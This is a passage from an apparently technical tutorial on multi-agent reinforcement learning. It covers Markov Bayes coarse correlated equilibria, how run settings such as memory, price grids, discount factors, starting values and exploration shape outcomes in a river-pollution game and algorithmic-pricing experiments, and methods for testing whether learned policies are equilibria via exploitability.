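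This speed requires each agent to be able to look up the expected reward and next state for each of its actions, given the others' current policies. The bound also has large constants. For two agents with two actions each and 46 periods, it guarantees a gain of at most 1 per cent of the maximum total reward only after about 2.6 trillion rounds. In nine small random games with two periods, the gain fell at the predicted rate. For the river, the known last period is a more serious drawback, because it makes cooperation unravel.

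### What ordinary runs approach in a discounted game

Many modellers run actor-critic or policy-gradient learning in a discounted game that has no last period and belongs to none of the favourable classes. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what such a run approaches if its policies never settle. It can't in general be a stationary Markov CCE, since finding one is PPAD-hard. They propose a new kind of equilibrium, the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE), which works as follows:

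1. A lottery picks a complete set of stationary policies π, one per agent.
2. Chance picks a state s, with the frequencies with which those policies visit the states.
3. The agents see s but not π. From s, they can only infer which policies are more likely.
4. Each agent either lets a mediator choose its current action according to π or commits to a fixed action b. From the next period on, everyone follows π.

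The lottery is an MBCCE if no agent can lower its expected cost by committing, in any state that occurs:

E[ Qᵢ(s, a; π) ] ≤ E[ Qᵢ(s, (b, a₋ᵢ); π) ]

Here Qᵢ(s, a; π) is agent i's discounted cost when the agents take joint action a in state s and follow π afterwards. The expectation is over the policies that may be in use in s and the actions they prescribe.

In a game with one state, an MBCCE is an ordinary CCE. If the lottery always picks the same policies and they visit every state, the condition is the one-deviation principle, and the policies are a Markov perfect equilibrium. A stationary Markov CCE first averages the agents' actions in each state and then computes future costs as if everyone always followed the average, whereas an MBCCE computes the future costs of each set of policies separately and then averages them. In the river example with γ = 0.5, tossing a coin every period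 to choose between always dump and grim trigger was not an equilibrium, but a lottery that picks one of them permanently is an MBCCE, as is any lottery over Markov perfect equilibria. A linear program can therefore find the best lottery over a fixed list of candidate policies, although the modeller still has to find good candidates.

### The regret behind it

The corresponding measure of regret is called adaptive Markov coarse regret. At every visit to a state, it asks what an agent would have saved by taking action b on that visit only, if everyone had then followed the policies in force at the time. It adds up these savings over all visits to the state and picks the best b in hindsight:

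(1/T) Σₛ Σᵢ max over b of [ Σₜ ( Vᵢ(s; πₜ) − Qᵢ(s, b; πₜ) ) ]₊

The inner sum covers the periods in which the state was s, Qᵢ(s, b; πₜ) averages over the others' current actions, and [ ]₊ replaces negative totals with zero. Computing the measure doesn't require guessing how the other agents would have learned after a different action. If the measure goes to zero, every limit of the joint record of states and policies is an MBCCE for the two kinds of run that D'Andrea and Light consider.

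An agent can provably achieve this through two familiar tasks: following a no-regret rule in each state and accurately estimating the Q-values under the current policies. The measure differs from the average regret in the individual states by at most 2N times the average error in those estimates, where N is the number of agents.

In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates values and the actor adjusts action probabilities. In D'Andrea and Light's version, the agents observe each other's actions, and the critic's step sizes shrink more slowly than the actor's, so the estimates keep up with the changing policies. Exploration declines towards zero, but slowly enough that the agents keep trying every action in every state. The regret measure then converges to zero with probability 1, provided that random play can lead from any state to any other.

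Policy gradient achieves the same with less information. Each agent keeps its policy fixed until the game stops at random, then updates it using only its own costs. Leonardos and colleagues analysed essentially this procedure in potential games. The discounted cost that follows an action replaces the critic's estimate, and the gradient steps keep regret low in each state.

The guaranteed speeds are very different. For policy gradient, the expected measure falls at least as fast as E^(−1/3) after E episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. For actor-critic, the exponent depends on the number of agents and on how many steps it may take to get from one state to another. On the river it is just below 1/12, so halving the bound takes over 4,000 times as many periods. Both theorems require tables, and the step sizes must shrink on a set schedule. A run with neural networks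 or constant steps may behave similarly, but the theorems don't cover it.

If the policies settle, every state keeps a positive share of the visits, and the measure vanishes, then the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The wider set matters when the policies don't settle. D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse. For any MBCCE, one can construct learning rules that have vanishing regret and accurate values and whose record approaches that MBCCE. Those two properties alone therefore can't guarantee that the record approaches a smaller set. However, the constructed rules may rely on prior agreement between the agents, and a particular actor-critic method may reach only a small part of the set.

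### The investment example

D'Andrea and Light use a game between two investors, restated here in costs, to show how large the set can be. The economy is in a good or a poor state. Each agent pays 1 per period in the poor state and nothing in the good one, plus 1/2 whenever it invests. From the poor state, the chance of moving to the good state is 1/3 if one agent invests and 2/3 if both do. The good state lasts another period with probability 3/4 whatever the agents do, so neither invests there. The discount factor is 0.8.

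In the poor state, suppose the agents invest with probabilities x and y. By investing now instead of not investing, agent 1 lowers its discounted cost by

(1 − 2y)/(6 + 4x + 4y)

It therefore prefers to invest if its partner invests less than half the time. This gives three Markov perfect equilibria: only agent 1 invests, only agent 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2. Stationary Markov CCEs have the same three pairs of investment probabilities.

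The MBCCEs fill a region. Suppose that, when the economy is in the poor state, the policies in force are equally likely to be (2/3, 0) or (0, 2/3). Neither pair is an equilibrium. Under the first, agent 1 could reduce its cost by about 0.04 by investing with certainty. Under the second, doing so would raise its cost by the same amount, and the agent doesn't know which pair is in force. Its average gain from switching is therefore zero, so the lottery is an MBCCE, and each agent invests a third of the time. At the other extreme, the policies in the poor state are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability 5/17 each and (1, 1) with probability 7/17, so each agent invests 12/17 of the time. Every equal pair of investment probabilities between 1/3 and 12/17 is possible in an MBCCE, whereas a Markov perfect equilibrium allows only 1/2.

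Starting from the poor state, the agents' average cost per period is 0.75 in each of the three Markov perfect equilibria, 0.81 in the first lottery and 0.71 in the second. Learning that satisfies the regret condition may therefore leave the agents worse or better off than any Markov perfect equilibrium would.

The example shows what the condition permits, but a real run may not wander through the region. The two equilibria with a single investor are strict, so by Giannou and colleagues' theorem, policy gradient that starts near one of them probably converges to it. If several runs split evenly between these two equilibria, the pooled data would show each agent investing half the time, as in the randomised equilibrium. A modeller can distinguish the two cases by saving the policies during each run, but not from total investments alone.

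## Setting up the run, and how the settings decide which equilibrium appears

A modeller can rarely use convergence theorems to predict which equilibrium a run will reach. In the river example, independent Q-learning can reach any of the three deterministic equilibria. The outcome often depends on settings that look like technical details, such as the initial Q-values.

### What the agents remember

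Without memory, each plant's table has only two entries, and always dumping is the only equilibrium, but learners don't always reach it. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that Q-learners without memory in a family of prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate most of the time, in irregular cycles.

A cycle on the river begins with both plants treating. Each occasionally tries dumping and pays only 1, so its estimated cost of dumping slowly falls below that of treating. When one plant starts to dump, its neighbour pays 5 for treating and soon starts dumping too. Both plants now pay 4, and their estimates for dumping rise quickly. They rarely try treating, so their estimates for treating still reflect the time when both treated. Treating soon looks cheaper, both plants return to it, and the cycle restarts. Banchio and Mantegazza call this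 spontaneous coupling, because the plants' errors become correlated even though the plants explore independently.

This cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because dumping always saves 1 against a neighbour that can't remember it.

The paper approximates the learning process in continuous time, for agents with identical starting values. In its games, each agent can put money into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. Cooperation can persist if the share of periods in which the agents act at random is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The river game is equivalent to the case g = 1.5 with rescaled payoffs, so its threshold is 42 per cent. If the plants act at random in 10 per cent of periods, the approximation has a cooperative state in which they prefer treating 97 per cent of the time. Some starting values lead to this state, and others lead to permanent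 dumping.

A modeller can recognise this problem by plotting the Q-values and seeing that the estimates for the two actions keep crossing. Low costs when the agents have no memory are also a warning sign. With long memories, however, the Q-table quickly becomes too large to fill.

### The action grid

The river game has only two actions, but a modeller of prices or quantities has to choose a grid of possible values. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example. Two identical firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time. Each chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the equilibrium price of the single-period game to slightly above the monopoly price. Both remember last period's two prices, so this is the pricing game from earlier sections, with 225 states and 3,375 table entries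 per firm. The firms use independent Q-learning with a step size of 0.15 and γ = 0.95, and explore less over time.

The paper measures the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the single-period equilibrium and 100 per cent if the firms share the monopoly profit. It averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 runs, although the firms didn't communicate and weren't programmed to keep prices high. A separate test is needed to tell whether their policies are equilibria.

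A coarse grid can distort such results by leaving out the equilibrium price. In this experiment, rounding the single-period equilibrium price up to the next grid point gives a profit gain of 12 per cent without any cooperation, and rounding it down gives −2 per cent. The modeller should therefore compute the equilibria of the game on the grid and compare the results with them.

If the price grid is fine, the table may have too many entries to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms for each grid size and two million periods per run. On a scale from 0 at the single-period equilibrium to 1 at the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. The standard deviation across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 200.

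That agreement between runs does not show that the result is accurate. With 15 prices, each firm makes about 590 updates per table entry, but with 200 prices the table has eight million entries and the firm never visits most of them. The starting values probably determined much of the result. Calvano and colleagues let each run continue until the strategies were stable and found a smaller effect, and the profit gain at 100 prices was 70 per cent. The two papers use different measures, but a modeller who refines the grid should also lengthen the run and slow the decline in exploration.

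### The discount factor

The discount factor γ is part of the game, but it also affects how fast the agents learn. In the pricing experiment, lowering γ to 0.35 reduced the average profit gain from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Theory predicts this fall, but not the slight rise that followed when γ was lowered further. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the gain rose because new information has an effective weight of α(1 − γ) in the table, so a lower γ makes the agents react more strongly to each other's exploration.

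At the other extreme, realistic patience can make tabular learning impractical. If firms change prices every hour and discount profits by 5 per cent a year, 1 − γ is about 0.000006. With a step size of 0.15, it would take about 790,000 updates to halve the error in the value of an action that leads back to the same state. A modeller who chooses γ = 0.95 for convenience should state that the simulated firms are much less patient than this.

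Trying several values of γ helps detect both problems. If cooperation persists at values where no cooperative equilibrium exists, or disappears as γ approaches 1, the learning process is probably the cause.

### Starting values

Starting values matter most when the agents explore little, because they then determine which actions the agents ever try. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, in self-play, where both agents act on the same Q-table, some starting values can lead the agents from always dumping to win-stay, lose-shift. The agents can't end at tit-for-tat in this setting, because only the three policies derived earlier are fixed points of the Bellman equation.

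Suppose first that the plants don't explore, have just both dumped, and start with a table in which dumping looks better in every state. They still learn to treat if the starting values are optimistic, meaning that they understate the costs, within certain limits. On the river at γ = 0.9, the conditions are:

- After mutual dumping, the value of treating starts between 30.5 and 40.
- After mutual treatment, the value of treating starts between 20 and 30.5, and below the starting value of dumping after mutual dumping.

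For example, let the starting values be 35 for treating and 30 for dumping after mutual dumping, and 26 for treating and 21 for dumping after mutual treatment. The step size is 0.15. The proof follows the plants through three phases:

1. **Dumping.** Both plants dump, so the only entry that changes is the value of dumping after mutual dumping. It rises from 30 towards 40, the true cost of dumping forever, and passes 35 after 46 periods. Treating then looks better in that state.
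2. **Alternating.** The plants treat after mutual dumping and dump after mutual treatment, a policy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. The value of dumping after mutual treatment rises from 21 towards 30.5, the discounted cost of alternating forever. It passes 26 after four rounds, so treating then looks better in that state too.
3. **Treating.** Both plants now treat in every period. The value of treating after mutual treatment falls from 26 towards 20, while the value of dumping stays at 26.1, so they never switch back.

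If the initial estimate for treating after mutual dumping were above 40, the first phase would never end. If the initial estimate for treating after mutual treatment were above 30.5, the plants would alternate forever at an average cost of 3 per period, although alternating isn't an equilibrium. The lower limit of 20 ensures that treating doesn't start to look worse in the third phase.

The final policy is an equilibrium, but some values in the table are wrong. The table gives 26.1 for dumping after mutual treatment, while the true value under win-stay, lose-shift is 20.8. The plants never visited the states in which only one of them had dumped. They would dump there, as the equilibrium requires, only because the starting values favoured it.

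A modeller can start from the Q-values for play against an opponent that acts at random. In the river example, these are 26 for treating and 25 for dumping in every state. They don't meet the conditions above, which are sufficient but not necessary. Two plants that share this table and don't explore still reach win-stay, lose-shift, and treat in every period from the 16th onwards. If only the starting values change, to the correct ones for always dump (41 for treating and 40 for dumping), the plants dump forever and their eventual cost is twice as high.

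Exploration can reduce this dependence. Calvano and colleagues also started from values for a random opponent, and tried several alternatives. The profit gain was lowest with starting values for the single-period equilibrium or grim trigger, but stayed well above 70 per cent in every case. In the main experiment, random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times, after which the starting value has a weight of only 4 per cent. A modeller can check whether the starting values have a lasting influence by counting the entries that were never updated and by repeating the run from very different tables.

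### Step size and exploration

With exploration, the proof must also show that occasional random actions don't push the plants off this route. Bertrand and colleagues bound the number of such actions in a phase and how much each can change a Q-value. If both are small enough, the ordinary updates still determine the order in which the policies change. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agents reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy if the step size and the exploration rate are small enough.

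The estimates in the proof are very cautious. On the river, if dumping starts with an advantage of 5 in every state, they would require an exploration rate of about 10⁻³⁴. In simulations, much higher rates still led to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 periods for each combination of step size and exploration rate, all with optimistic starting values. Smaller step sizes and exploration rates led to cooperation more often. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the Q-values evolved almost as they did without exploration, while at 0.2 no run led to cooperation. These runs used γ = 0.6 and a game with g = 1.8, in which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for any γ above 0.125. The river game is less favourable because γ must be at least 0.5.

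Constant exploration also changes which policies are best responses. Suppose each plant follows win-stay, lose-shift but takes the other action with probability ε. Treating after mutual treatment is then worthwhile only if

0.9(1 − 2ε)(2 − 6ε) ≥ 1

which requires ε to be at most about 0.10. Above that, a neighbour's punishment is too hard to distinguish from its random actions.

Even a low exploration rate makes grim trigger hard to sustain. At ε = 0.01, one of the plants dumps by chance after about 50 periods on average. Both then dump until they happen to treat in the same period, which takes 10,000 periods on average, so they would spend only about 0.5 per cent of the time in the cooperative state. Under win-stay, lose-shift, they instead return to treating after one period of mutual dumping. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger in their pricing experiment, and give the same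 explanation.

A small step size makes the table less sensitive to chance events but lengthens each phase in proportion to 1/α. In the river example, the first phase takes 46 periods at α = 0.15 and about 6,900 at α = 0.001. A modeller who stopped after 2,000 periods with the smaller step would wrongly conclude that the plants had settled on dumping.

Many experiments start with a lot of exploration and reduce it over time. In the pricing experiment, a firm chooses its price at random with probability exp(−βt) in period t, where β = 0.000004, so the probability halves every 173,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues tested 100 values of β together with 100 step sizes between 0.025 and 0.25. The average profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent. It tended to be highest when β and the step size were both low, but lowering either too far reduced it.

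The schedule has to suit the size of the table. Adding a third firm lowered the average profit gain from 85 to 64 per cent, but the table also grew from 3,375 to about 50,000 entries. With slower decay and a smaller step size, the gain with three firms rose to almost 75 per cent. Much of the original drop was therefore due to insufficient learning rather than competition.

### Shared tables, separate tables and untried actions

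A shared table halves the number of values to learn, but it forces both agents to follow the same policy, so the run can't reach an equilibrium in which they behave differently. Sharing also makes coordination easier, because both agents change their policies at the same time.

Suppose the plants have separate tables and start with the values for a random opponent, except that plant 2's values for treating are 27 instead of 26. In the sixth period, plant 1 treats while plant 2 still dumps. Plant 1 pays 5, and its estimated cost of treating after mutual dumping rises to 26.2, above the 26.1 for dumping, so it would dump the next time it reached that state. With a shared table, both plants would have treated and paid 2 each.

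Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners move between several strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. A modeller who wants to predict what separately owned programs will do should give each learner its own table, and treat self-play as a quick way to find candidate equilibria.

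The modeller also has to decide whether agents update the value of only the action they took or of every action. A plant that knows the costs can work out what the other action would have cost, given what its neighbour did. If the plant has no memory and updates both values in every period, dumping always costs 1 less than treating in the new data, and the coupling described above disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that agents that update all actions at the same speed learn to play a dominant action if they have one.

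Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested how the choice of which estimates to update affects prices. Two firms sell identical products at a cost of 2 per unit, customers pay at most 10, and the firms ignore future profits. When the firms updated their estimates for every price, prices quickly fell to just above cost. When they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, prices settled far above cost. Random exploration lowered these prices only a little. Letting the firms use the fact that demand falls as the price rises lowered them much more, because it rules out some of the estimates for untried prices.

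When the firms had memory and put a positive weight on future profits, full updating still led to prices above the competitive level, though significantly lower than when the firms updated only the Q-value of the price they had charged. This is compatible with the theory of repeated games, because full updating changes how fast the agents learn each Q-value but leaves the correct values the same, so the cooperative equilibria still exist.

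In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work that the important difference is how the firms explore. The firms in that work explore mechanically. Their starting values are so optimistic that each price they try earns less than expected, so they move on until they find one worth keeping. Calvano and colleagues maintain that random exploration leads to genuine collusion even if firms update only the value of the price they charged. A modeller can separate the effects of the updating rule and the exploration method by running all four combinations.

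### The number of runs and the stopping rule

A single run shows that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. If 3 per cent of runs reach a certain equilibrium, the chance of never seeing it is 74 per cent in ten runs and 5 per cent in 100. For an outcome that occurs in about half of runs, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points with 100 runs and about 3 with 1,000. The runs should use different random numbers and, if the modeller wants to know which equilibria exist, different starting tables.

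Calvano and colleagues stopped a run when neither firm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods, or after a billion periods. Nearly all runs met the first condition, typically after hundreds of thousands or millions of periods. This condition requires the whole policy to be stable, including in states the firms rarely visit, but the policy may be stable because the firms have stopped experimenting. Two million periods into a run with β = 0.000004, a firm makes only about 28 random choices in the next 100,000 periods, far too few to retest the 3,375 entries in its Q-table.

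A fixed number of periods is simpler and makes runs easier to compare, but some runs may end during a transition. In either case, the modeller can continue a sample of finished runs, first without exploration and then with some exploration restored. If the policies change without exploration, the run was too short. If they change only when exploration is restored, they were stable because the agents had stopped trying alternatives.

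### Neural networks

With a neural network, the modeller can't set each starting value separately, and an update can change many values at once. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small network with deep Q-learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The network first played 500 iterations against a random opponent, which gave it roughly the optimistic values described above, and then played against itself while the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The agents began by always defecting and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. Unlike the tabular learners, they first learned to cooperate in states where only one agent had defected, and learned to defect in those states last.

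*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) trained the firms in the pricing game with soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks learn both the values and a randomised policy. The firms could choose any price in a range, and each observation also changed the estimates for similar prices. Training lasted 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for tabular Q-learning. If firms changed their prices every hour, 50,000 periods would still take almost six years.

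The outcomes were less cooperative. Over 100 runs, the profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and averaged about 30. Choosing prices uniformly at random would give about 40 per cent, so a positive profit gain alone is weak evidence of what the firms have learned. In 36 per cent of the tests, a firm could not gain by undercutting its rival for one period.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method. It reached profit gains above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods, but the firms charged high prices whatever their rival did. Depending on the learning method, the average profit gain in the same market was about 85 per cent, about 30 per cent or above 80 per cent. These methods also differ in how they explore and how they treat future profits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the networks.

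Neural networks also need a different stopping rule. A soft actor-critic policy always keeps some randomness, so its prices never become exactly constant. Frick trained for a fixed number of periods, then switched learning off and tested each firm's average price in each state.

### Reporting a spread of outcomes

An average over runs can describe an outcome that never occurs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs on the river end with win-stay, lose-shift at a cost of 20, and the rest end with always dump at a cost of 40. The average cost is 28, but no run ends with that cost. It is more informative to report how many runs ended with each pair of policies, what each pair costs, and how many runs never settled. With 100 runs, the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

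When there are too many different policies to list, the modeller can group the runs by the behaviour they lead to. Calvano and colleagues do this for their main experiment:

| Behaviour at the end of the run | Share of runs | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 87% |
| Constant but different prices | 36.6% | 86% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 85% |
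| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79% |

The headline figure of 85 per cent does not show these differences. Although the firms are identical, only slightly more than a quarter of the runs ended with both charging the same constant price.

Each policy should stay paired with the one it learned alongside. Frick warns against averaging policies across runs, because no firm follows the average policy. Combining policies from different runs can be just as misleading. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained firms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered much of the loss as the firms continued to learn.

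The frequencies also depend on the settings, so they aren't fixed probabilities for the game. In the river example, changing the starting table can change the outcome from treatment in every run to dumping in every run. A margin of error covers only the chance variation between runs with the same settings. A result such as "win-stay, lose-shift in 60 of 100 runs" should therefore be reported with the memory, grid, discount factor, starting values, step size, exploration schedule, updating rule and stopping rule that produced it. The modeller should also repeat the experiment over a plausible range of settings and report the range of frequencies.

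## Testing whether the result is an equilibrium

A training run produces one policy per agent. If the game is small enough for a computer to list its states, the modeller can check exactly whether these policies are an equilibrium.

### The test as a procedure

1. Switch off learning and save every agent's policy.
2. For each agent i and each state s, compute the discounted cost Vᵢ(s) when everyone follows the saved policies. This takes one linear equation per state.
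3. Pick one agent and hold all the other policies fixed. Solve the remaining one-agent problem by dynamic programming, which means applying the Bellman equation repeatedly with the true costs and transition probabilities. The result is the lowest cost the agent could reach, Vᵢ*(s).
4. Record the saving from every starting state: eᵢ(s) = Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ*(s)
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other agent.

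The saving eᵢ(s) is agent i's exploitability from state s. If it is zero for every agent from the starting state, the policies are a Nash equilibrium. If it is zero for every agent from every state, they are a Markov perfect equilibrium. If it is at most ε for every agent, they are an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium.

Step 3 needs the true costs because the learned Q-values may be wrong for actions that the agents rarely tried. In the pricing game with 225 states and 15 prices, 180 sweeps through the 3,375 entries cut the initial error to a ten-thousandth of its size at γ = 0.95. An ordinary computer can do these roughly 600,000 updates in well under a second.

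The modeller also has to decide whether the saved policies include exploration. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies a version of the pricing game with only two prices. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of that game at γ = 0.95 only if the firms choose at random in less than about 29 per cent of periods. A pair of policies that passes the test without exploration can therefore fail it when exploration is included.

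### Two plants that play tit-for-tat

Suppose a run on the river ends with both plants playing tit-for-tat, so that each copies the other's last action. Each plant's best response is to treat in every state, and the test gives these discounted costs at γ = 0.9:

| Last period | Cost of following tit-for-tat | Lowest possible cost | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both treated | 20 | 20 | 0 |
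| Only the neighbour dumped | 28.95 | 20 | 8.95 |
| Only the plant itself dumped | 31.05 | 23 | 8.05 |
| Both dumped | 40 | 23 | 17 |

The test confirms that the pair is a Nash equilibrium when play starts from mutual treatment, but not subgame-perfect. If one plant dumps alone, for example, the other is due to retaliate but would save 8.95 by forgiving. Testing only the starting state would not have revealed this.

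Papers summarise these savings differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum over all agents "NashConv" and the average "exploitability". After a one-sided dump, the two plants' savings add up to 17 and average 8.5, while the larger one is 8.95. Whether a result is an ε-equilibrium depends on the largest saving, so the average can make a result look closer to equilibrium than it is.

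Checking only single departures is quicker, and by the one-deviation principle it is enough to confirm a Markov perfect equilibrium. But if some single departures are profitable, the gain from one can be much smaller than the exploitability. After mutual dumping, a tit-for-tat plant saves 8.95 by treating once and then returning to its rule, but saves 17 by treating from then on. An agent could depart in every period, so if the largest gain from a single departure is g, its exploitability can be as high as g/(1 − γ), or 10g on the river.

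### Why a flat learning curve proves nothing

Modellers often plot each agent's cost during training and stop when the curve is flat. The curve shows only the costs the agents incurred, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on what they could have done instead.

Two plants that always treat, regardless of history, each have a flat cost curve at 2 per period. Two plants that use grim trigger and start from mutual treatment have the same curves, because the pairs differ only in how they would react to dumping, and no plant in either pair dumps. In the first pair, each plant could cut its discounted cost from 20 to 10 by dumping forever, so its exploitability is 10. In the second pair, each plant's exploitability is zero.

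More data from the same path of play doesn't help. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, prove this for programs that learn by copying recordings of equilibrium play. In their example, agent 2 can steer play into a state where the two agents play a game that favours agent 1. Agent 2 never does so at equilibrium, so the recordings don't show how agent 1 should play there. A copy of agent 1 has to guess, and agent 2 may then gain by steering play into that state. For every copying method, there is a game in which the copied policies stay exploitable however many recordings the method uses. The amount an agent can gain by deviating from these policies grows in proportion to the length of the game.

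### Errors in the measurement

If the modeller simulates the discounted costs instead of solving for them, the simulation has to stop at some point. With costs of at most 5 per period, the part after T periods is worth at most

5γᵀ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 50·0.9ᵀ, which falls below 0.01 at T = 81. At γ = 0.99 it doesn't fall below 0.01 until T = 1,077. For the pricing game at γ = 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that profits after the first 165 periods make up at most 0.1 per cent of a firm's discounted profit.

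Policies that randomise also require averaging over many simulations. If the discounted cost has a standard deviation of 3 between simulations, estimating its mean with a margin of error of 0.01 takes about 360,000 simulations. Far fewer are enough to detect that a plant could save 8.95.

The test should also use the game's discount factor. Frick trained pricing agents to maximise their long-run average profit, then evaluated deviations at γ = 0.95, and notes that more deviations become profitable as this factor falls. The same policies can therefore pass or fail depending on the discount factor chosen for the test, which was not used in training.

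Low exploitability doesn't guarantee that the policies resemble an equilibrium. At γ = 0.33, just below the threshold of 1/3 for grim trigger, two grim-trigger plants that start from mutual treatment each pay 2.99 and could save only 0.015, or 0.5 per cent, by deviating. But always dump is the only one of the river's three deterministic equilibria that still exists at this discount factor, and it costs twice as much. A modeller who wants to know what equilibrium play would cost should repeat the test at slightly different parameters.

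### Learned best responses in large games

Exact dynamic programming is impossible if the game has too many states to list. But with the other policies fixed, the remaining problem has only one agent, so the modeller can train a new learner on it. The learner's saving is a lower bound on exploitability, because no policy can save more than a best response. If the learner saves nothing, either the policies are an equilibrium or it failed to find a better policy.

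Timbers and colleagues trained such learners for two-player zero-sum games, combining neural networks with a search through possible continuations. They first tested them on games small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the learned responses achieved between 86 and almost 100 per cent of the true exploitability.

They then tested the learner on a version of Texas hold'em with restricted bet sizes and about 44 trillion distinguishable situations, against simple opponents whose exploitability they could calculate. The learner found 98.9 per cent of the exploitability of an opponent that plays at random, but only 69 per cent for one that always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge found 64.6 per cent for the random opponent and 99.1 per cent for the one that always calls. Each method gives a lower bound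 on exploitability, so the modeller can run several and keep the largest bound. Here that would have recovered at least 98.9 per cent for both opponents.

The chess results show how a learner can fail. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play and search. The learner beat the version of this agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but none saved after 100,000 steps or more. The researchers believe it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is weak evidence that those versions were hard to exploit, since they were weaker than the best chess programs.

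In Go, the learner found a way to beat an agent that had won every test game against two established Go programs. The learner steered play towards final positions that the agent misjudged. Under the computer's scoring rules, stones that human players would have removed as dead still counted, and the agent passed in positions it had lost. When the agent was given more time to search, the learner took longer to find the exploit but still found it.

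Matches between trained agents are a poor substitute for this test. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy won only about 30 per cent of what a best response could have won from a weak agent. An equilibrium policy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so an agent can lose to it narrowly and still be highly exploitable.

Learned responses are also slow to compute. In Leduc poker, an exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds, five million times as long. The modeller should therefore use dynamic programming wherever it is feasible, and otherwise test the learner first on a small version of the game with a known answer.

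Learned best responses can also be used during training. *ApproxED* (2023) uses them to estimate how exploitable its policies are, and trains the policies to minimise that estimate. On a range of games with continuous actions, this worked better than earlier methods, which often cycled or diverged. The final test then needs a newly trained opponent, because the policies may have adapted to the weaknesses of the one used in training.

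### Auctions and contests with several stages

A lower bound on the gain from deviating can show that policies are not an equilibrium, but the modeller needs an upper bound to show that they nearly are. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) presents a test that provides an upper bound under certain conditions. In the paper's games, each bidder has private information, such as an item's value to it, and can bid any amount. A policy is a function from everything the bidder knows to a bid, so there are infinitely many possible deviations.

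The test divides both the information and the bids into a grid. It simulates many games against the other bidders' fixed policies, and then finds the best response that uses only grid points. Two errors push the result in opposite directions:

- A coarse grid leaves out good deviations, so the estimated saving is too low and can even be negative.
- With few simulations, the estimate is too high, because the test picks the response that did best in the sample, partly by luck. If 100 responses are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the best one will look about 0.25 better than it is.

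Pieroth and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations and a fine enough grid, the estimate is an upper bound on the gain from switching to any deterministic policy that doesn't react abruptly to small changes in information. The other bidders' policies must not react abruptly either, and payoffs must be continuous. They show why these conditions are needed with an example in which an opponent rewards an agent only for choosing exactly √2. None of their grids includes √2, so the test never finds the best deviation, however fine the grid.

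Auctions of indivisible items violate the continuity condition, because a slightly higher bid can change the winner. Pieroth and colleagues therefore checked the test on an auction with a known equilibrium, where the true gain from deviating is zero. With a grid precision of 64 and about two million simulations, the estimated gains were close to zero.

They then used the test on learned policies that match no known equilibrium. In one auction, three bidders with values between 0 and 1 compete for two items sold one after the other, and each winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidders are identical, and the auction has a known equilibrium in which they all use the same policy. But when each bidder had its own neural network, training consistently led to policies in which two bid more than in that equilibrium and one bid less. Each bidder's estimated gain from changing policy alone was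 below 0.001, compared with an expected payoff of about 0.25, so the test supports a new, asymmetric equilibrium.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of stages. It took about two minutes for two stages and five hours for four. Checking an equilibrium is easy in a game with few states, but with private information even checking an approximate one can be NP-hard. The test also checks only for Nash equilibrium, so policies with threats that no bidder would want to carry out can still pass.

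### The dispute over learned punishment

The pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues has led to the most detailed argument about what such tests prove. After training, they forced one firm to undercut its rival for one period and then let both return to their learned policies. The rival cut its own price, and both firms typically returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to punish deviations and that the high prices were genuine collusion.

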